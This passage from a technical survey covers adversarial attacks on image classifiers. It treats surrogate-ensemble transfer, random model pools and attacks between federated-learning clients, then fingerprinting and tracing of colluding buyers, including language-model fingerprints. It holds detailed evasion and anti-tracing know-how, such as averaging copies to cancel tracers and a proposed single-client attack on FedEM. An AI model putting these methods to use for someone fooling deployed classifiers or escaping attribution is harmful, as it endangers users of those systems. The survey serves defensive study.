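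Under this relation, each doubling of the number of surrogates adds the same amount to the success rate. If success rises from 20% with one surrogate to 80% with 64, each of the six doublings adds 10 points, so going from 32 to 64 surrogates adds as much as going from one to two. This growth is much slower than the roughly linear rise that Zhang and colleagues reported for rewritten copies. Chuan Liu and colleagues describe the victim's loss as falling exponentially with T, but they also fit it with straight lines against the logarithm of T, which means the fitted loss drops by a constant amount with each doubling of T.

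The relation can't continue indefinitely, because in this example success would reach 100% at 256 surrogates. Attacks that accept any wrong class reach 100% with far fewer surrogates, so the team had to reduce the permitted change from 8 to 2 to see success rise with the number of surrogates. The slow growth therefore offers little protection to a seller who worries about any error, since a few surrogates may already be enough.

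The log relation also depends on the attack. The main method in the scaling study searches for places where the surrogates' individual optima lie close together and the loss changes slowly. With ordinary averaging, the method from the 2017 momentum paper, success still rose with T, but more slowly and not along a straight line. When the team averaged many surrogates this way, the gradients increasingly cancelled and the search made little progress. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021) had already identified differences between the surrogates' gradients as a problem in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, and designed a method to reduce them.

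The scaling study offers a theorem as motivation. If the surrogates are independent draws from a population that includes the victim, the distance between the attacker's picture and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of surrogates. The loss is almost flat near its optimum, so the gap in loss shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/T. For the usual classification loss, the theorem puts that gap at about D/(2T), where D is the number of values in the picture. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with 64 surrogates the gap would be about 1,176. The losses in the experiment were usually below 10, so the theorem clearly describes far larger numbers of surrogates. The team treats it only as a sign of convergence, partly because public models trained on the same data aren't independent draws.

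Although the surrogates were ordinary models, using more of them also made the attack work better on defended models. Its success rate rose by more than 20 percentage points against adversarially trained classifiers and by more than 30 against DiffPure, which tries to clean an input before classifying it. With image encoders as surrogates, the attack also succeeded on several commercial systems that handle both images and text, which newer versions have since replaced.

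### How much depends on the number

A larger random selection is also more likely to include a model that resembles the victim. If 8 of the 64 surrogates are close relatives of the victim, one random surrogate is a relative 12.5% of the time, but a random set of eight contains at least one relative 68% of the time. Some of the gain in the scaling study may come from this effect. Colluders with copies of one classifier don't depend on such luck, because every copy they hold is a close relative of the victim's.

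The choice of surrogate can distort results even with a single model. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, changing the surrogate produced high success rates under a common test protocol, which suggests that such tests can overstate an attack's merits. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, finds that fusing several surrogates improves transfer. It also notes that several studies test images with more numerical precision than an image file can store, and recommends saving them in an ordinary format before testing.

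The variety of surrogate models seems to matter separately from their number. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) compares attacks with four, six and eight surrogate architectures, and every attack improved as the number of architectures rose. One of the attacks uses several checkpoints from each network's training as extra surrogates. Its success rose with more architectures even though its total number of surrogates stayed at 28. If only the number of surrogates mattered, its success should have stayed level.

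The attack method can matter more than the number of surrogate models. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) tests a new attack on systems that handle pictures and text. Removing surrogates made the attack less successful, but with one surrogate it still did better than an older attack with three.

### A server that chooses a model at random

A company can train many networks, keep them on its server and answer each query with one chosen at random. *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, 2018) tests pools of 10, 20 and 50 networks that differ in their random starting weights. In the main tests, the attacker has full knowledge of one network from the pool.

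The table shows accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 pictures with a pool of ten, when the attacker used projected gradient descent to aim for a chosen class. The amounts of change are on a scale of 0 to 1, and the largest makes many pictures hard for people to recognise. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was about 84%.

| What answers the query | Change of 0.01 | Change of 0.03 | Change of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
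| The network the attacker knows | 74.5% | 43.5% | 15.8% |
| A random network from the pool | 82.5% | 71.7% | 58.1% |
| A majority vote of the pool | 87.6% | 84.8% | 66.5% |

One query in ten should reach the network the attacker knows. With a correction for this, the other nine networks are right about 75% of the time at a change of 0.03, compared with 43.5% for the known one. The pool helped less on German traffic signs, where a randomly chosen network was right 64.7% of the time at the middle strength of attack, down from 96.0% on unaltered signs.

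If an attacker can submit the same picture repeatedly, the company draws a network from the pool each time, so a picture that fools only some of the networks will probably succeed eventually. The majority vote avoids this because it always gives the same picture the same answer, but the company has to run every network on every query.

Zhou and colleagues also made new copies of a network without retraining, by adding small random noise to its weights. At a change of 0.03, one noisy copy was right 77.5% of the time, but a majority vote of ten was right only 67.3% of the time. The vote probably cancels much of the noise, as averaging does for colluders, and so gives an answer closer to that of the original network, which the attacker had fooled.

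In one further experiment, the attacker combined ten networks drawn from a pool of 100, and a majority vote of ten networks drawn separately from the same pool classified the resulting images. The two groups would share one network on average. The attack mostly failed if it stopped as soon as the attacker's combined networks predicted the chosen class. It succeeded more often if it continued until they predicted that class with high confidence, but the images were then visibly distorted.

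The experiment doesn't vary the number of networks the attacker holds, so it can't show how quickly the protection weakens as that number grows. Zhou and colleagues argue that if an attacker trains a group of models, the company can use a pool of such groups and be as safe as before. This is too optimistic if the attacker's models and the company's come from the same training process, because the company's secret networks then share the errors that extra surrogates help the attacker find.

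### Clients in federated learning

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a classifier together without sharing their data. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends the updated weights to a server, which averages them. In the basic version, every client ends up with the same model, so clients can attack one another as easily as buyers with identical copies can.

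Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, compare this with clients that train alone and with a personalised method called FedEM. In FedEM, the clients jointly train three component models, and each client mixes their outputs in its own proportions:

h_c = π_c1 h₁ + π_c2 h₂ + π_c3 h₃

where h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the components and the weights π_c1, π_c2 and π_c3 depend on client c's data. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for 40 clients with differing data. An outsider attacks with a model trained separately. The last two rows add adversarial training, in which the clients also learn from adversarial examples.

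| How the clients train | Unaltered pictures | Attack by another client | Attack by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| Alone, each on its own data | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| FedEM | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| One shared model, adversarial training | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| FedEM, adversarial training | 66% | 48% | 62% |

When all clients share one model, adversarial training helps far more against outsiders than against other clients. Adding personalisation raises accuracy under attack by another client from 30% to 48%, but lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures by 14 points. Some of the errors under attack are ordinary mistakes, because the attacker alters pictures from its own data, which may be unfamiliar to the victim.

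Kim and colleagues also tested attacks by up to three cooperating clients, each with data from a different underlying distribution. The clients separately computed changes to the same picture and then averaged them. Against FedEM, the attack was more successful with more clients. When FedEM was combined with adversarial training, extra clients made no difference, and the team concludes that this defence protects every mixture of the components.

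This is a weak form of collusion, in which the clients average finished changes instead of using all their models together to search for one. As with watermarks, averaging three changes that point in unrelated directions gives a change only 58% as large as each original. The clients therefore use little more than half the change they are allowed, unless they scale the average up.

The structure of FedEM suggests a stronger attack that a single client could carry out. The server returns all three components to every client, so a malicious client lacks only the victim's three weights. It can search for a picture that all three components assign to the same wrong class. The wrong class then outscores the right one in every component, and therefore in any mixture of them, because the weights can't be negative. Such a picture would fool every client that hasn't trained its model further on its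 own. Adversarial training may make these pictures rare, but the test with three clients didn't include a search for them.

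## Identifying the colluders afterwards

A seller can also try to find out who was behind a successful attack. Differences between copies affect where an attacker's search ends, so an adversarial example may carry traces of the copy it came from. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues suggested that a seller could record each copy's attractors and match adversarial examples to them. *Sitatapatra* (2019) had already reported a simple version, in which each network contained different secret polynomials. The team trained a separate program on 5,000 adversarial examples to recognise which network each one came from, then tested it on 10,000 others. Adversarial examples with large, coarse changes were the easiest to attribute.

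### A tracer in every copy

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, turned this idea into a full procedure. The seller trains one original model, C, and adds a small second network, the tracer T_i, to buyer i's copy:

M_i(x) = C(x) + α T_i(x)

The original model's scores lie between 0 and 1, and the tracer's between −1 and 1. The tracing tests use a weight α of at most 0.15. The formula resembles the one for attractors, but the seller designs the tracer to be read after an attack.

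The tracer has to be easier to fool than the original model, so that an attacker's search changes the tracer's outputs first. Fang and colleagues therefore train it to turn its output vector by a set angle in response to faint noise. They traced 31.8% of adversarial examples to the right copy with an angle of 15°, 98.0% with 75°, and slightly fewer with 90°.

The seller needs to train only one tracer, because every copy uses the same outputs in a different order. An output that counts towards "stop" in one copy might count towards "yield" in another. Any two copies may have at most one output in the same place.

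To trace an adversarial example, the investigator runs it through every copy and notes the two classes with the highest scores. The top class is probably the attacker's wrong class, and the runner-up is probably the original one. The investigator then calculates

T_i(top class) − T_i(runner-up)

for each copy and names the copy with the largest difference as the source.

Suppose the original model gives an altered sign scores of 0.50 for "stop", 0.30 for "yield" and 0.20 for "speed limit 50", and α is 0.15. The table shows two copies whose tracers have the same three outputs in different orders.

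| | Tracer's outputs (stop, yield, speed limit 50) | Copy's scores | Answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | −0.8, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.380, 0.435, 0.215 | yield | 0.9 − (−0.8) = 1.7 |
| Copy 2 | 0.1, −0.8, 0.9 | 0.515, 0.180, 0.335 | stop | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 |

The investigator would conclude that the attacker used copy 1. A search on that copy favors inputs that raise its tracer's output for "yield" and lower its output for "stop", but it doesn't favor inputs that do the same on copy 2.

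### Accuracy with a single attacker

Fang and colleagues tested the method with five copies, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time. They used four attacks that need only labels. Two of these, the boundary attack and HopSkipJump, also appear in the tests of attractors. For each combination of attack, network and dataset, they made 1,000 successful adversarial examples on one copy. The table gives the share they traced to the right copy with α set to 0.15. Mini-ImageNet, one of the datasets, contains larger pictures in 100 classes.

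| Dataset and network | Boundary | HopSkipJump | QEBA | SurFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 98.0% | 97.5% | 98.0% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 97.8% | 90.2% | 92.8% | 94.2% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 95.7% | 96.4% | 96.7% | 94.7% |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 95.6% | 95.2% | 95.6% | 94.0% |
| Mini-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.5% | 94.2% | 96.4% | 93.3% |
| Mini-ImageNet, VGG-19 | 93.4% | 90.7% | 92.7% | 93.3% |

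At this weight, the tracer lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point. Tracing was less reliable with a weight of 0.05, especially for SurFree, which follows the shape of the boundary without estimating slopes. At that weight, the team traced only 70.0% of SurFree's examples on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16.

These totals make the method look somewhat better than it is, because they include examples that fooled only the attacker's own copy. If the victim's car reads the sign correctly, there may never be an investigation. With HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, 892 of the 1,000 examples fooled only the source copy, and the team traced all of them. It traced 81 (75%) of the 108 that transferred. The method did much better on QEBA's transferable examples, tracing 322 of 342.

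Tracing also gets harder with more buyers. With ten copies, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 was still above 96%, but it should keep falling as copies are added because of the ordering rule. No two copies can use the same two outputs for "stop" and "yield", since they would then agree on two places, which the rule forbids. Ten outputs form only 90 ordered pairs, so a ten-class model allows at most 90 copies, though Fang and colleagues propose scrambling the tracer's input to make more. When the same two classes lead on every copy, the investigator is comparing different pairs from one list of ten outputs. The attacker's pair has to rank above only four others when there are five copies, but with nearly 90 it would almost have to be the highest output paired with the lowest.

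### Two colluders and more

Fang and colleagues assume a single malicious buyer in their main experiments, but they also ran one test with two. The colluders used the boundary attack on CIFAR-10 and required each example to fool both of their copies. Tracing accuracy fell from 98.0% to 50.0%.

That figure is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't define a correct answer when there are two culprits. If only one of them counted as correct, the seller would score 50% by always naming one of the two at random, which would still be useful. If naming either one counted, half of the accusations were false.

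The test didn't include averaging, which requires scores, but the formula shows what it would do. The mean of r copies is

C(x) + (α/r) × (T₁(x) + T₂(x) + … + T_r(x))

Each tracer's weight drops to α/r. The tracers can also cancel completely, because they share one list of outputs. Suppose a third copy in the road-sign example has the outputs 0.9, 0.1 and −0.8. The three copies' outputs then add to 0.2 for every class, so the average always gives the same answer as the original model. With ten classes, ten copies could cancel in this way if each output counted once towards each class. Most groups of ten would cancel only partly.

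An attack on such an average finds the original model's errors, where the tracers' outputs are more or less accidental. By this rule, the investigator would still pick the copy with the largest difference, and its owner could easily be innocent.

To address this, Fang and colleagues also give each copy a different main classifier, trained so that the classifiers' gradients are at right angles. This raised the accuracy against two colluders to 97.5%. But the classifiers must be trained jointly, which becomes impractical with many buyers. The test used six classifiers and only two colluders, so it provides little evidence about larger groups.

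*Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example* (Cheng, Min and colleagues, 2023) uses a different kind of trace. It gives each copy a random mask, and the copy ignores the pixels under its mask, so an attack on that copy tends to leave them unchanged. This method also assumes a single attacker. *Identification of Collusive Adversaries from a Single Adversarial Example via Machine Learning Watermarks* (Hu, Cheng and Dou, 2024), an undergraduate project, replaces the random masks with an anti-collusion code. A pixel should stay nearly unchanged only if every colluder's copy ignores it, so the nearly unchanged pixels reveal the logical AND of the colluders' masks.

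Hu and colleagues consider colluders who make separate adversarial examples and then merge them, for instance by averaging. The reasoning should also apply when colluders search jointly on averaged scores, because a pixel that every copy ignores has a gradient of zero. However, the investigator needs the unaltered picture and the number of colluders, and must compare the example with every possible group of that size. Among 100 buyers there are 161,700 groups of three and about 75 million groups of five.

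### A code in the weights

If the colluders release a model instead of an altered picture, the owner has far more to examine. Chen, Rouhani and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMarks*, put an anti-collusion code into the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The owner starts with a trained network and retrains it briefly for each buyer, minimising

L₀ + γ × MSE(f_j − Xw)

L₀ is the ordinary loss, and w is a list of weights from one layer, averaged over the layer's output channels. X is a secret matrix that converts this list into a shorter one, and f_j is buyer j's fingerprint. MSE, the mean squared error, measures how far the shorter list is from the fingerprint, and γ sets how strongly training pulls them together. The owner builds the fingerprint from the buyer's codeword the same way as in the seven-buyer code for pictures.

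Colluders can average their copies' weights to make a new network. Because multiplying by X is linear, the new network contains the average of their fingerprints, which the owner can decode just as with averaged pictures.

The main test used a code for 31 buyers that can identify up to five colluders. Chen and colleagues simulated 1,000 random groups of each size. With five colluders or fewer, they identified every colluder and accused no one falsely. With larger groups, detection fell and false accusations appeared. Chen, Rohani and Koushanfar (2018) report in the preprint of *DeepMarks* that detection eventually settled at 19.35%, or 6/31, which is the share of colluders the owner would catch by accusing six of the 31 buyers at random.

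Chen and colleagues compared their code with an ordinary watermark for neural networks in a test where three buyers averaged the marked layer. The combined network classified 92.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, about the same as the unmarked original. They identified the colluders 100% of the time with their code and 3.84% of the time with the ordinary watermark, which was not designed for this purpose. Detection was much less reliable when small groups of colluders overwrote the marked layer, although the owner keeps that layer's position secret.

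Newer fingerprints don't necessarily solve the problem. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that buyers of fingerprinted image generators can easily merge their models into one whose fingerprint doesn't reliably match any of theirs.

Codes in the weights don't help identify the colluders in the road-sign example, because they combine only their copies' outputs and don't share the copies. The investigator has only the defaced sign, so there are no weights to inspect. Ordinary buyers with hard-label access couldn't average the weights anyway.

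### Language models and secret questions

Colluders who combine outputs are easier to trace if they offer the combined model as a service, because the original model's owner can then send it prompts. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) consider an owner who gives copies of a language model to many companies, which host them for the public. A fingerprint is a pair of texts, a harmless-looking prompt and a plausible but unusual response. The owner trains the copy to give that response to the prompt, and can later send the prompt to a suspicious service to see whether it responds the same way. Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 such pairs into Llama-3.1-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, without significantly reducing its performance.

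If every copy has its own fingerprints, companies that pool their copies can notice when one gives an odd response and suppress it, by voting or by refusing to answer when the copies disagree. To counter this, the owner assigns each fingerprint to each copy with probability p, so that any small coalition shares some fingerprints. To find the source, the owner tries all M prompts on the service. For each expected response, the owner adds a point to every copy that has that fingerprint, then names the copy with the most points.

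The analysis assumes that when all the coalition's copies agree, the service gives their answer. This resembles the marking assumption for films, under which pirates do not change the positions where their copies agree.

Nasery and colleagues tested coalitions of three among 2,048 copies, with p at 0.243. Detection was nearly perfect once the owner used more than 2,048 fingerprints, or about 500 per copy. All three colluders then share about

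2,048 × 0.243³ ≈ 29

fingerprints. If the service refuses to answer whenever its copies disagree, these 29 still respond, so each colluder gets 29 points. An innocent copy has about seven of the 29 on average, and one with all of them is practically impossible.

The paper also proves a guarantee for the worst possible strategy within this assumption. With at most K colluders among N copies, the owner identifies at least one of them with probability 1 − δ if M is on the order of

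2^K × K^(K+1) × log(N/δ)

The number of fingerprints required depends heavily on the size of the coalition and very little on the number of copies. For 2,048 copies and a 1% chance of failure, the constants in the proof give a requirement of about 33,500 fingerprints in total, or 5,600 per copy, for three colluders. For four, the requirement rises to about 850,000 in total, or 106,000 per copy, which is more than four times as many as the team managed to insert. The test with three colluders needed far fewer fingerprints than the proof requires, so the method may also work against somewhat larger coalitions, though without a guarantee.

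Nasery and colleagues expect coalitions to stay small because running K copies for every query costs K times as much. This argument is reasonable for a company answering millions of queries, but less convincing for classifier copies, since someone who needs one altered road sign has to run the extra copies only while searching for the alteration.

*Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) proposes a more systematic assignment, in which every pair of copies shares at least two fingerprints. It needs at least N(N − 1) fingerprints for N copies, or 90 for ten copies and about 4.2 million for 2,048.

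### What a trace proves

Even a correct trace leads only to a copy, and its buyer may not be the attacker. The buyer may have lent the car to someone, or a thief may have broken into the buyer's account. This could weaken the deterrent that Fang and colleagues hope tracing will provide. Nicholson (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, trained a network to recognise which of five attack methods had altered a picture and, in most cases, at what strength. It was right 99.4% of the time, but knowing the method hardly narrows the list of suspects, because anyone can download a published attack.

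The risk of accusing an innocent buyer is higher than the tracing accuracies suggest, because Fang's rule always names a buyer, even when none was involved. Suppose investigators examine 100 altered signs. Buyers acting alone made 80 of them, and people without a copy made the other 20 using public models. If the method traces 95% of the 80 correctly, it names the right buyer for 76 signs and an innocent one for the other 24. The investigators could require a minimum score before accusing anyone, as watermark detectors do, but they would then miss some real attackers.

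Owners of language models have an advantage because they can query a suspect model as often as they like. In the method of Nasery and colleagues, the owner picks each unusual response at random from a few candidates. With three candidates, an unrelated model gives the chosen response at most a third of the time. If a suspect model gives the expected responses to all 20 prompts, the chance of a false match is below one in 50 million by their bound. An investigator with a single defaced sign cannot repeat the test, although several signs by the same attacker would help.

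An accused buyer could also object that the seller made the evidence, since the seller has every copy and could produce an adversarial example on any of them. *Hey, That's My Model!* addresses a related problem for language models by using cryptography to make forging a fingerprint computationally infeasible. A court should rely on tracing an adversarial example only if there is a comparable safeguard or an independent investigator can establish where the example came from.

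Deterrence is most plausible when the seller knows the buyers and they have something to lose. A company that hosts a language model under contract can lose its licence, and a doctor who deceives an insurer's classifier can lose the right to practise. Car owners are usually identifiable too. But the seller may know an online subscriber only by an email address and a stolen credit card, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers would respond to tracing by protecting their identity. An attacker who buys several subscriptions under false names gets the copies needed to weaken the trace, and if the seller still identifies one of those copies, the name on the account does not reveal who the attacker is.
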